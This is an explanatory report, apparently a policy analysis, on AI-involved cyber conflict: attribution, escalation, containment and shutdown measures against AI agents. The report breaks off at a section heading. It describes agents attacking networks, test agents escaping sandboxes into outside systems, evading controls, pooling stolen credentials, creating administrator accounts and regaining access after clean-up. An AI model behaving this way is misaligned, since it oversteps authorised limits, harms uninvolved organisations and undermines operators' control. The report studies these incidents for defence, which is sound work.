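# Conflicts involving advanced AI systems: attributing attacks, controlling escalation and limiting damage

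## What an AI-involved conflict is and the ideas needed to judge one

An AI-involved conflict is a hostile exchange in which AI systems carry out attacks, advise decision-makers, or are the target. The publicly known cases since 2025 are mostly attacks on computer networks. In November 2025, Anthropic, the US company that makes the AI model Claude, disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to break into networks abroad. A year later, AI-driven intrusions had become an everyday problem for government agencies, banks and companies in dozens of countries.

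Anyone responding to such an attack faces several questions at nearly the same time: how to stop the damage, which system is behind it and who runs that system, whether a state is responsible, how serious the attack is, and what reply would end the conflict without escalating it. All of these questions arose in cyber conflict long before AI. AI makes the attacks faster and lets more people mount them. Investigators also have to consider whether anyone ordered the attack at all, which they seldom had to do before AI.

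### Agents, operators and providers

A large language model by itself only produces text. An AI agent is such a model placed inside software that lets it act. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes the usual design as a loop. The model writes a plan, picks a tool such as a web browser or a program that runs code, uses it, evaluates the result and chooses the next step, while a memory stores what has come up so far. The loop can run for dozens of steps without human intervention. To break into a computer system, an agent takes the same steps as a human intruder. It surveys the target, finds a weakness, writes code to exploit it, gets in and copies the data out. An autonomous cyber agent is an AI system that plans and carries out an operation like this with little or no human direction.

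The software around the model is easy to obtain. Security agencies call these programs "agentic offensive frameworks", and many began as tools for red teaming, which means attacking one's own network to test it. Artex and Cairn are the best known. The user types a goal in ordinary words, and the framework turns it into machine commands for its agents (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

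The operator of an agent is the person, company or state body that runs it and sets its task. One operator can run many agents. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, about 17,000 people ran more than 1.5 million agent accounts, an average of nearly ninety each. The provider is the company that hosts the model and can see and close the accounts that use it.

A hosted model runs on its provider's machines and customers reach it over the internet, so the provider can cut them off. In mid-2026, a US export-control directive barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, which led to both being disabled for every customer. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. After that, nobody can recall it, and an operator who runs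 it privately has no provider monitoring its use.

This distinction is less clear in practice. The Russian state-backed group APT28 used a data-stealing program against Ukrainian targets that queried an open model through the US company Hugging Face, so a host was involved even though the model was open. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Alexander Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has pointed to illegal resellers of access to hosted models. In those cases, the provider hosts the model and can see the account, but probably not the person using it.

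### Four cases, three of which can look alike

A state may use AI agents against another state. In 2025, Anthropic found an operation that it assessed with high confidence to be an example. The attackers told Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that the job was legitimate security work, and aimed the agent at roughly thirty targets around the world. The agent carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. Microsoft has since reported that prominent Chinese state-backed groups use Artex.

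Criminals and other private actors may use agents too, and they need less skill than they once did. The FBI says Artex lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once.

Some systems go beyond what their operator ordered. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The July intrusion into Hugging Face was one of these incidents. The operators were running tests and had no dispute with the outsiders whose systems the models entered.

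Finally, states may attack each other's AI projects, for instance by corrupting a rival's training data or disabling its data centres. AI is the target of these attacks but need not be the weapon, since human hackers or missiles could also do the damage.

To the victim, an attack by a state, an attack by a gang and an AI agent operating outside its intended limits can look the same. Suppose a finance ministry discovers that an intruder found a forgotten access key, tried it against hundreds of services and gained privileged access to the ministry's cloud systems in under three hours. (Canadian officials have handled incidents that fast, from the choice of target to privileged access.) A foreign intelligence service may have directed an agent at the ministry. A gang may have directed one at every finance ministry in the region to find any it could break into. Or a software company may have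 been testing an agent on a practice network that it failed to disconnect from the internet. The ministry's logs could be nearly identical in all three cases.

Victims have difficulty telling these cases apart because the tools and methods of entry overlap. Criminals and state-sponsored groups both use Artex, and most of the models that strayed in the summer of 2026 used basic means such as reusing exposed credentials, which is also how a great many ordinary intruders begin. The cases differ in the instruction the operator gave, but the record of it is on the operator's machine or with the provider, where the victim can't get it. Later events may help. A ransom demand suggests criminals, although a state can fake one. AI laboratories have more difficulty than other victims because they could also mistake a stray agent for sabotage by a rival state.

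### Attribution and escalation

Attribution means establishing who is behind an attack, and the term covers three separate things. Technical attribution identifies the system and its operator. Investigators might show, for example, that the commands came from a copy of Artex on a server that a particular group rents. Legal attribution determines which state, if any, is responsible for the act. If that group is a unit of a foreign intelligence service, the foreign state is responsible. Political attribution is the decision whether to make the finding public. A government that is sure of its finding may still keep quiet to protect its source.

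A finding of one kind does not establish the others. Anthropic's disclosure in 2025 combined a technical assessment with a public accusation, but a company cannot settle whether China is legally responsible. AI agents make even the technical assessment harder. Investigators have long recognised human hacking teams by their habits, and Csernatoni and Pawlak expect this to work less well when thousands of agents act for one person and nothing visible links them to that person. Two unrelated groups that run the same framework on the same model will presumably show much the same habits.

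Escalation is an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that at least one side regards as significant. The two sides may therefore disagree about whether escalation has occurred.

Escalation is deliberate when one side intends it, as when a state that has so far only spied on a rival's power grid cuts off a city's electricity to force a concession. It is inadvertent when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory. For example, a state sends an agent to copy files from a military network, and the rival, which also uses that network to command its nuclear forces, mistakes the intrusion for preparation for a first strike. Escalation is accidental when it results from an act nobody ordered, such as a malfunction in which an agent told to copy one ministry's files spreads to a hospital network and shuts it down. Analysts compare the gravity of such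 steps using an escalation ladder, which ranks hostile acts. Herman Kahn's ladder is the classic example.

Writers do not always distinguish between the last two forms. The Just Security article's warning of "inadvertent nuclear escalation" covers both an operation that a rival misreads and one that spreads beyond its intended scope. The distinction matters because misreading calls for better communication between rivals and a better understanding of what each fears, whereas malfunction calls for technical limits on the agent.

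Decades of offensive cyber operations between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation. The same article attributes this partly to human operators, who calibrated the operations and could pause, redirect or abort them. It describes autonomous agents as unlikely to change this pattern, but likely to bring more frequent attacks on military systems and to fail in ways that people understand less well than the failures of older tools. It also treats an operator losing control of an agent altogether as a serious possibility.

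Mistakes about attribution and mistakes about escalation make each other worse. If the victim of a stray AI agent mistakes its actions for a state attack and retaliates, the retaliation is deliberate. The accused state knows it ordered no attack, so it will see the retaliation as unprovoked.

### How things stood in late 2026

Until the autumn there was more evidence of capability than of harm. Software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but in late September, Martin noted, nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" since September. On 30 November the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). The agency had responded to numerous incidents involving these frameworks at federal civilian agencies,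 at state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and at operators of critical infrastructure. A spokesperson declined to tell Greig how many federal agencies attackers had hit. Firms that help breach victims told Reuters that they had seen between 30 and 100 percent more breaches over the past month than a year earlier, though that figure does not show how much of the increase was due to AI.

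Both agencies thought the methods were old. CISA wrote that the frameworks change the speed of attacks and the number of targets, but not the tactics used or the vulnerabilities exploited. The NCSC thought the agents work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn from failure at once and cost little to run, but exploit no new weaknesses. It said good practice could have prevented "nearly everything" it had seen. It added that the present frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, though this may change if later ones prioritise stealth. At least one report is hard to reconcile with this view. Amazon described Chinese hackers who broke into several Asian universities and allegedly used Cairn to discover a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

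Attackers were using cheap models, so their attacks don't show what the most capable models can do. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Constantin (2026) gives the counts as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12 in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. No model had completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

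*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives most of the details of the set-up, which determine how much one can conclude from the results. AISI built the network with the US security firm SpecterOps and did not deliberately leave a way in. The network had three separately managed Windows environments (corporate, management and research), a dedicated workstation for privileged administration, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. Each model started on one outside computer with network access but no credentials for the Windows systems. AISI told it only to recover the stored, scrambled password of the research environment's built-in administrator. The models studied the protocols, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for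 GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Several conditions favoured the attacker:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the versions open to the public.
- Nobody was watching. The network had no security team and no human or AI response to incidents.
- One Windows protection for stored credentials was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.
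- A mistake in the router's configuration let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside, so they could skip the step of first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

The network was also small and had no real users or cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. But AISI thought the models' results could improve with better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide.

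So the test is strong evidence that these models can find their own way through a carefully built network when nobody interferes, but much weaker evidence about how they would do against alert defenders. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, describes a September test in which the model scored 100 percent on simulated network attacks but only 52 percent on evasion, hardly better than its predecessor. It did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

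AISI nevertheless thinks its results support the "Critical" rating OpenAI gives both models. OpenAI reserves that rating for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) a week after stressing how familiar the attacks were. The two positions are compatible because the earlier one was about the attacks then reaching victims, and the later one is about frontier models, whose abilities may eventually become available to ordinary attackers.

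Governments intend to use agents themselves. The cyber strategy that the White House released on 6 March 2026 commits the United States to adopting agentic AI rapidly, in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption". The article in Just Security interprets "disruption" as a commitment to offensive use. As a benchmark for what states might want, it describes an agent that can do alone what now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. According to the article, such an agent might be feasible before 2030. A break-in for $168 does not meet that standard, because a long campaign also requires the agent to stay hidden, coordinate many copies and keep itself supplied with computing power.

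### Whether ordinary security practice is enough

Many security professionals think known methods can manage most of this. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) collected their arguments in September. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne took the summer's stray agents seriously, but rejected the idea that an AI that can hack everything would therefore control everything. Matt Hartman, formerly of CISA, pointed to controls companies could apply to their own agents, such as limiting permissions and watching for anomalous behaviour. He accepted that these would make the agents somewhat slower and less capable.

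Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could build a network of hijacked machines able to take over the whole internet. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the exploitation would work, how the network would persist or how it would escape law enforcement.

Matt Tait, who once worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued that the most capable models could not copy themselves out and run on ordinary computers, because they need specialised machines that amount to supercomputers. This seems a good answer to the fear that a model will escape, but it does not cover the whole threat. An agent can attack outsiders while its model stays in the provider's data centre, and criminals who run Artex on a cheap open model do not need the largest models.

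The NCSC's experience supports the broader claim that good practice is enough. The AISI result is some evidence against it, because Zero Energy followed many of the recommended practices and was still breached, though nobody was monitoring it. The sceptics seem most likely to be right about organisations that follow the basic practices and have people watching their systems at night. Automated defence cannot yet replace those people. David Chismon of the NCSC judged in September that defenders could not use AI as freely as attackers can.

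Many organisations have neither. For *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, Zurier (2026) spoke to practitioners, mostly from companies that sell security products, who agreed with CISA about the basics but worried about who would apply them. Harry Thomas of Frenos described the person at a small water utility who gets the alert at two in the morning and may have to work out what to disconnect without cutting off the water.

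## Stopping the damage while an attack is under way

The person at the water utility can start stopping the attack without knowing who is behind it. Nearly everything useful in the first hour happens on the victim's own machines, such as copying logs, disconnecting computers and cancelling passwords. These steps work in much the same way against an intelligence service, a gang or a stray test agent, and the victim is allowed to take them whoever the attacker is, so a wrong guess about the attacker does little harm at this stage.

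In July 2026, Hugging Face responded to an attack by AI agents without knowing which model the agents used or who ran them. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the flaws the intruder had used, rebuilt the compromised machines, cancelled the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution.

### The order of work

Responders should copy the logs first because later steps destroy them. Switching off a machine erases its working memory, and rebuilding it erases the disk. Responders need those records to find the other machines the intruder reached. Copying them takes minutes if the organisation already sends its logs to a separate computer, and should not delay the other steps. Analysing them takes longer. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, and the commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could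 not tell a defender from an attacker. It finished the work with an open-weight model on its own machines, and advises others to have one ready before an attack.

Next, responders isolate the affected machines, ideally by cutting the network connection and leaving the power on. Then they revoke credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens). Isolation alone would not have protected the finance ministry in the earlier example, because an intruder with a valid key can return from another computer. Isolation still comes first, because if responders issue new keys while the intruder controls a machine that stores them, the intruder gets those too.

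After that, the victim needs help from others. The provider of a hosted model can suspend the operator's account, and a cloud company can suspend rented servers. The victim has to identify the account or server, but not the person or state behind it. If the operator runs an open-weight model privately, only the host of any rented servers can help.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require large providers to keep the technical ability to suspend accounts, slow a model down or stop it. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, and an appeal would not suspend the order. The bill covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI and offer it to others. It also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or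 other structured testing", which might include intrusions like those of summer 2026. But its definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that a test no longer counts as red-teaming once the agent gets out of that environment.

If the attack is still spreading, responders turn to broader measures. They can segment a network, dividing it into parts that cannot reach each other, or shut down the data centres the agents run on. These measures hurt bystanders, because a single cloud region may serve thousands of customers who have nothing to do with the attack.

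All of these measures are containment, which stops the attack from spreading or acting further. The next step is neutralisation, which removes the attacking system. Restoring normal service makes sense only after that.

### Why neutralisation has to come before restoration

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) is the most detailed public scheme for containing an AI system that nobody controls. Gruetzemacher writes that lifting containment without neutralising the threat "essentially resets the clock". Whatever drove the attack is still there, whether it is a program left on a server, a stolen key or an agent still working on its task.

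According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in a cybersecurity test had gained administrator control of an internal software service. The company took the service offline on 5 July 2026, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over two days it blocked the flaws they had used and restricted the requests agents could make to the service. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents began reaching the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw in the same service. They then broke into Hugging Face.

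The repairs had closed one way out but had not changed the models, which kept looking for ways around tasks they could not solve as set. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response had not realised how much the agents were communicating with each other. On 19 July, agents using another model found key material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access.

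The second clean-up went much further. Responders disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and began rebuilding the compromised cluster. They also blocked the test from running. By 23 July OpenAI had reported shutting down all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July it found one more version running. It now decides case by case which work may resume, with restrictions and monitoring.

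OpenAI had an advantage over most victims because it controlled both the machines and the models. A ministry under attack from outside can remove the intruder's foothold and close the way in, but the operator can open a new account and try again. Preventing that depends on the provider, the cloud host or the police.

Gruetzemacher recommends that systems return in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until responders have verified that the threat is gone. Leaving containment in place indefinitely or replacing the equipment would be surest, but he thinks few would choose either unless the damage had been close to existential.

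### Circuit breakers and graduated measures

Gruetzemacher's framework covers strict loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. It therefore excludes an agent that still obeys a hostile operator, although many of the same measures would apply. He sees no use in a response plan when regaining control is impossible, since only preparation beforehand can help. He divides incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly into accidental and adversarial ones.

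In an accidental loss of control, no system is trying to defeat the responders. For example, many agents might react to one another so quickly that they exhaust an electricity supply before anyone can step in. Breaking the connection between the agents stops the process. For these cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which halt the process automatically at a fixed threshold. Engineers set them up in advance, and people can reset them quickly. Nuclear reactors, power grids and stock markets already have them.

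In an adversarial loss of control, the AI system intentionally works against human control and adapts to what responders do. Gruetzemacher recommends a planned series of increasingly severe measures, with a higher level of authority needed for each. Each measure stays in force until responders have verified that the threat is gone. (He calls these measures "escalatory", but they are steps against a machine, not against a rival state.)

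Three severity classes then set how drastic the measures may be:

| Class | What the incident justifies | Accidental: circuit breakers | Adversarial: graduated measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local action, at most within one data centre | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, limits on the rate of autonomous decisions, mandatory human approval | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI systems against the rogue one |
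| 1 | Significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, national network segmentation, emergency controls on computing power | Segmenting or shutting down networks, denying computing power, a coordinated international response |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting infrastructure links across borders | Shutting down power and production, and accepting catastrophic harm to prevent an existential outcome |

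Gruetzemacher classifies an incident by how deeply the AI is embedded in infrastructure. For adversarial incidents, he also considers how capable the system is, and for accidental ones, how fast events are moving and how tightly the systems are linked.

The class 2 circuit breakers are the weakest part of the scheme. Gruetzemacher himself thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable at that level, because a false alarm would be disastrous. He would consider them, with extreme thresholds, if people could no longer carry out containment themselves.

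At the lower levels, circuit breakers look like the more practical half of the framework because they need little political agreement. A government preparing to shut down networks or power, by contrast, would need rules on who may give the order. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) had already advised developers to prepare containment measures that are "rapid and flexible". Since July, OpenAI has been working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Axios also notes that the strongest systems run across many computers, so unplugging a single machine would not stop them.

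### Whether responders could tell the two kinds apart

The framework leaves out detection and verification. Gruetzemacher argues that a response should work even when both go badly. But responders who cannot tell whether they face an accident or an adversary do not know which column of the table to use.

The July intrusion is hard to classify even in hindsight. The agents got around controls, shared stolen credentials and coordinated their work, which looks adversarial. But OpenAI describes their actions as a by-product of trying to solve the test. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, likewise saw a narrow focus on the task and no broader goal. Gruetzemacher defines an adversarial system by its intention to undermine human control. It is debatable whether an agent that undermines control only to finish its task meets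 that definition. He also describes a type of accident in which many interacting systems resemble an adversary without any strategic intent, but he gives no test for identifying one.

The other problem is that developers have been slow to detect these attacks. OpenAI connected its own agents to the intrusion on 20 July, a week after it ended. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt then worked at OpenAI's offices for six days to understand what the agents had been doing, and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. Anthropic took even longer to discover its case. In July it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had reached the internet and broken into other organisations' systems, the earliest in April. IST notes that nobody was monitoring any of the summer's incidents in real time.

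Planners at RAND, a US research organisation, also assume a delay. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which players acting as the US president's top security advisers faced a global cyberattack. The players learned only about a week into the game that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, and they still did not know the agents' motives. Smith and colleagues wrote that delay into the scenario, so it is an informed expectation rather than a measurement.

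Gruetzemacher suggests that catastrophic incidents may be easier to detect than small ones. A large incident is plausibly easier to notice, but its size helps responders less in deciding whether a system is working against them. That decision depends on what the system does over time and on records that perhaps only its operator or provider has.

Responders who can't tell whether an incident is an attack or an accident can sensibly contain it first and work out which it is before resetting. Cutting a connection does some good in both cases, which differ most in what has to happen before the connection is restored. If responders mistake an attack for an accident, they reset too early and the attack resumes. The opposite mistake makes the outage longer than necessary. This does little harm at one data centre, but across a national network it could do more harm than the incident itself. The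 broadest measures therefore still require responders to know whether they are under attack, which is what they are least likely to know.

### Last resorts against an AI that has spread worldwide

The measures so far assume that responders can reach the machines the system runs on. In a RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) asked what the United States could do without that access if an AI were spreading worldwide and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. He considered only options that one country might carry out at short notice with global effect, and found serious problems with all of them.

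A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. At its peak, the pulse could induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. But buildings weaken it considerably, and a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth of its strength, so large data centres may be among the better-shielded targets.

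One explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses of unknown length between them. Nobody can know how well this would work without trying it. It would probably badly damage power grids, which people need to survive and to keep fighting the AI. It would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate.

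**A global internet shutdown.** Vermeer considers three ways to do this:

- The US government could stop the largest network companies from directing traffic. It would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- It could shut down the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. This looks more feasible, since nine of the twelve organisations that run them have their headquarters in the United States. But stored copies would keep many lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI may not need the names at all.
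- It could physically disconnect the places where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 of these exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

Shutting down the internet would disrupt finance, public safety and industrial control systems. Even if the shutdown worked, it would only contain the AI. People would then have to organise the AI's removal around the world without the internet.

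Defenders could use specialised AI against a rogue AI system. One type, "digital vermin", would copy itself widely and use up the computing power that the rogue system needs. Another, a "hunter/killer" AI, would find the rogue system and delete it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, partly because defenders could give a hunter whole data centres to run on. But nobody has built either tool for this purpose. Tight human control might leave a hunter too constrained to defeat the rogue system, while loosening that control might let the hunter become a second rogue AI.

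Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, would reserve such tools for neutralisation because they cannot immediately cut off the power, networks or computers an AI depends on.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools may offer no effective solution and that prevention is therefore essential. He deliberately excluded local measures, such as segmenting networks or cutting power to data centres, so his study does not show that containment in general is hopeless. He expects governments to depend on coordinated local and national action, which works at short notice only if they have already planned it.

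### What waiting costs

The Morris worm, a self-copying program released on 2 November 1988, showed how little time responders may have. Within 24 hours it had infected thousands of computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres, roughly a tenth of the computers then on the internet. Many administrators disconnected their machines, which also cut them off from the emails explaining how to remove the worm. Nobody was responsible for coordinating a response. Within days the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded the first Computer Emergency Response Team Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University, to take on that role.

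An invented example shows how an attack's spread affects the decision to shut down a network. An agent has compromised 100 systems, and the number doubles every two hours. Cleaning each system costs $10,000. Shutting down the network would stop the spread at once but cost $5 million in lost business. Meanwhile, the provider of the agent's model is trying to identify the operator's account, and closing that account would stop the attack at no cost.

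Shutting down at once costs $5 million, plus $1 million to clean 100 systems, for a total of $6 million. If responders wait eight hours for the provider, the number of systems to clean doubles four times to 1,600, and cleaning them costs $16 million. If the provider fails and responders have to shut down anyway, the total is $21 million.

The break-even wait is the time at which cleaning alone costs as much as acting at once, which is $6 million. Cleaning costs $1 million × 2^(*t*/2) after *t* hours, so the break-even wait is 2 × log₂ 6, or about 5.2 hours. Waiting is cheaper if the provider is certain to close the account sooner than that.

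Responders are rarely certain, so they may prefer to decide in steps. For example, they could give the provider two more hours and shut down if it has not succeeded by then. The table gives the chance of success that would justify each wait.

| Hours elapsed | Compromised systems | Cost of shutting down now | Cost if the provider succeeds within two hours | Cost if it fails and they then shut down | Chance of success needed |
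|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $6 million | $2 million | $7 million | 20% |
| 2 | 200 | $7 million | $4 million | $9 million | 40% |
| 4 | 400 | $9 million | $8 million | $13 million | 80% |
| 6 | 800 | $13 million | $16 million | $21 million | Never worth it |

At the start, a one-in-five chance that the provider will succeed is enough to justify a short wait. After four hours, waiting is justified only if the provider is very likely to succeed, and after six hours it is too late to wait even if success is certain.

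The result depends heavily on how many systems the attack has already reached and how many it could reach. If responders discover the attack only when it has reached 1,000 systems, the break-even wait drops to about 70 minutes. If only 500 systems on the network are vulnerable, cleaning all of them costs $5 million and the shutdown is never worth it. Dividing a network into sections before an attack helps because it limits how many systems one intruder can reach.

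Real attacks spread at uneven rates that responders seldom know. The Morris worm relied on a small set of known weaknesses, so administrators could stop it by fixing them. An AI agent can look for another way in, so its spread may be harder to predict.

Gruetzemacher suggests that a class of containment becomes justified when the damage from the incident exceeds a threshold roughly equal to the damage the containment would cause. If "damage" means harm already done, responders in the example would wait until cleaning cost $5 million, after about 4.6 hours, and then pay another $5 million for the shutdown. The total of $10 million is $4 million more than acting at once would cost. For an attack that is still spreading, the threshold should depend on the further damage that containment would prevent.

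### When the shutdown itself endangers lives

Money is a poor measure of harm if the network serves a hospital or a water system. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each hour a hospital group spends offline causes 0.02 deaths on average, because staff miss test results or treat patients late. If nobody stops the attack, it has a 5 percent chance of reaching the equipment that doses drugs and killing ten people, which is 0.5 deaths on average. A 12-hour shutdown would cause 0.24 deaths on average, so it is the safer choice. A 25-hour shutdown would cause as many deaths as the attack, and a three-day shutdown would be much worse, at 1.44 deaths.

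Whether to shut a system down depends on how long it will take to neutralise the attack, which responders have to guess when they order the shutdown. They also need to look for narrower measures, such as cutting a hospital's connection to the outside world while keeping the wards' network running, or disconnecting remote access to a water plant while staff run the pumps by hand.

Gruetzemacher wants every circuit breaker to disconnect by default if someone tampers with it. That is sensible for a cluster of AI chips, but switching off a hospital or a power grid is unsafe, and an attacker who knew that tampering triggers a shutdown could cause one deliberately. Systems like these need a default that keeps essential services running under local, manual control.

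Preparation can make a shutdown less harmful. If keeping paper charts and training staff to work from them halves the hospitals' deaths per hour offline, the break-even point moves from 25 hours to 50, which gives responders twice as long to remove the intruder. In the earlier money example, if preparation cut the cost of a shutdown from $5 million to $1 million, an immediate shutdown would be worthwhile. Acting at once would then cost $2 million, the same as waiting two hours for a provider that is certain to succeed.

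Gruetzemacher makes this argument on a national scale. Leaders are more likely to order a drastic shutdown in time if they know the country can get through it, so he prioritizes food, medicines and backup power. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but he says no state has acted on their findings. The AI Kill Switch Act takes a small step in this direction. Regulators would have to consider requiring companies to be able to switch services that depend on a model to a backup or an earlier version. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues more broadly that resilience should be core to a country's strategy for competing in AI.

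Gruetzemacher also wants safeguards that would make stopping an attack very costly rather than "impossible" in some cases. Hardware in autonomous robots could require regular authorisation from equipment that people control. Large power plants could have a physical shutdown switch that no cyberattack can override, and restarting them could require two people on site. These safeguards would take years to install, and he does not know which organisation could manage the effort.

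He hopes that resilience would also deter an AI system from trying to take control by making success less certain. This is the most speculative benefit, since it requires a system that weighs its odds and cares about the outcome. The agents of July 2026 were trying to pass a test, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a better-prepared power grid would have discouraged them. Backup power and paper charts are useful even if they deter no AI system, because they also help in storms, ordinary cyberattacks and equipment failures.

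## Tracing an attack to an AI system and to whoever runs it

Responders can contain an attack without knowing who is behind it, but police need a suspect, a provider needs to know which account to close, and a government considering retaliation needs to know whom to retaliate against. Technical attribution has four steps. Investigators recognise that an AI agent is at work, identify its software and model, match its actions to an account or to an operator's own logs, and name the person or organisation in charge.

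Different parties hold the evidence for these steps, and some of it disappears when the operator runs an open-weight model on its own machines:

| Party | What it can see when the model is hosted | What it can see when the operator runs an open-weight model privately |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Commands on its own systems, the credentials the intruder used, the addresses the traffic came from | The same |
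| Cloud host | Who rents a server, how they pay, traffic in and out | The same for any rented server the attack passes through, otherwise nothing |
| Provider | The account, the prompts, the model's output and its timing | Nothing |
| Operator | Its own instructions and whatever logs it keeps | The same, but no provider has a second copy |
| Intelligence services | Intercepted traffic, informants, and the operator's machines if they have broken into them | The same, and often the only outside view of the operator |

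When people run a model at home, the most serious loss is the provider's records. These show what the operator told the model to do, and they let the provider study attackers in bulk and compile figures that nobody can compile for models run at home. For example, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that 67.3 percent had used AI to make attack tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

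### Recognising that an agent is at work

Speed is the most obvious sign that an AI system is carrying out an attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, which Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state group, reached sustained rates of several operations per second, faster than a human can type. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out, which suggested that it was sifting stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

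Victims can't always tell from an attack's speed whether an AI system carried it out. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions from the intrusion of July 2026, which lasted about four and a half days. That averages fewer than three actions a minute, a rate that an ordinary script or a human team working in shifts could match.

The pattern of work is a better clue. Hugging Face described thousands of actions spread over many short-lived sandboxes (temporary, isolated computers), with a control channel that kept moving between public services. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions failed, but the attacker kept replacing failed approaches with new ones. A worm or a simple script would instead repeat the same steps on every machine.

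This clue may not last. In a study of detection for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect agents to vary their behaviour deliberately, stay below the thresholds that set off alarms, and blend in with the legitimate agents that companies now run on their own networks. In one attack in September 2025, the intruders hijacked agents that the targets had installed themselves and used them to manage the theft of data, so the agent in the victims' logs was their own.

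Judging how much of the work a human did is even harder. An intruder who asks a model for each command and pastes it in may leave much the same traces as an agent that runs on its own and stops for approval twice a day. The distinction makes little practical difference to the victim, but it matters later, when someone has to decide whether a person ordered the particular act that did the harm.

### Identifying the software and the model

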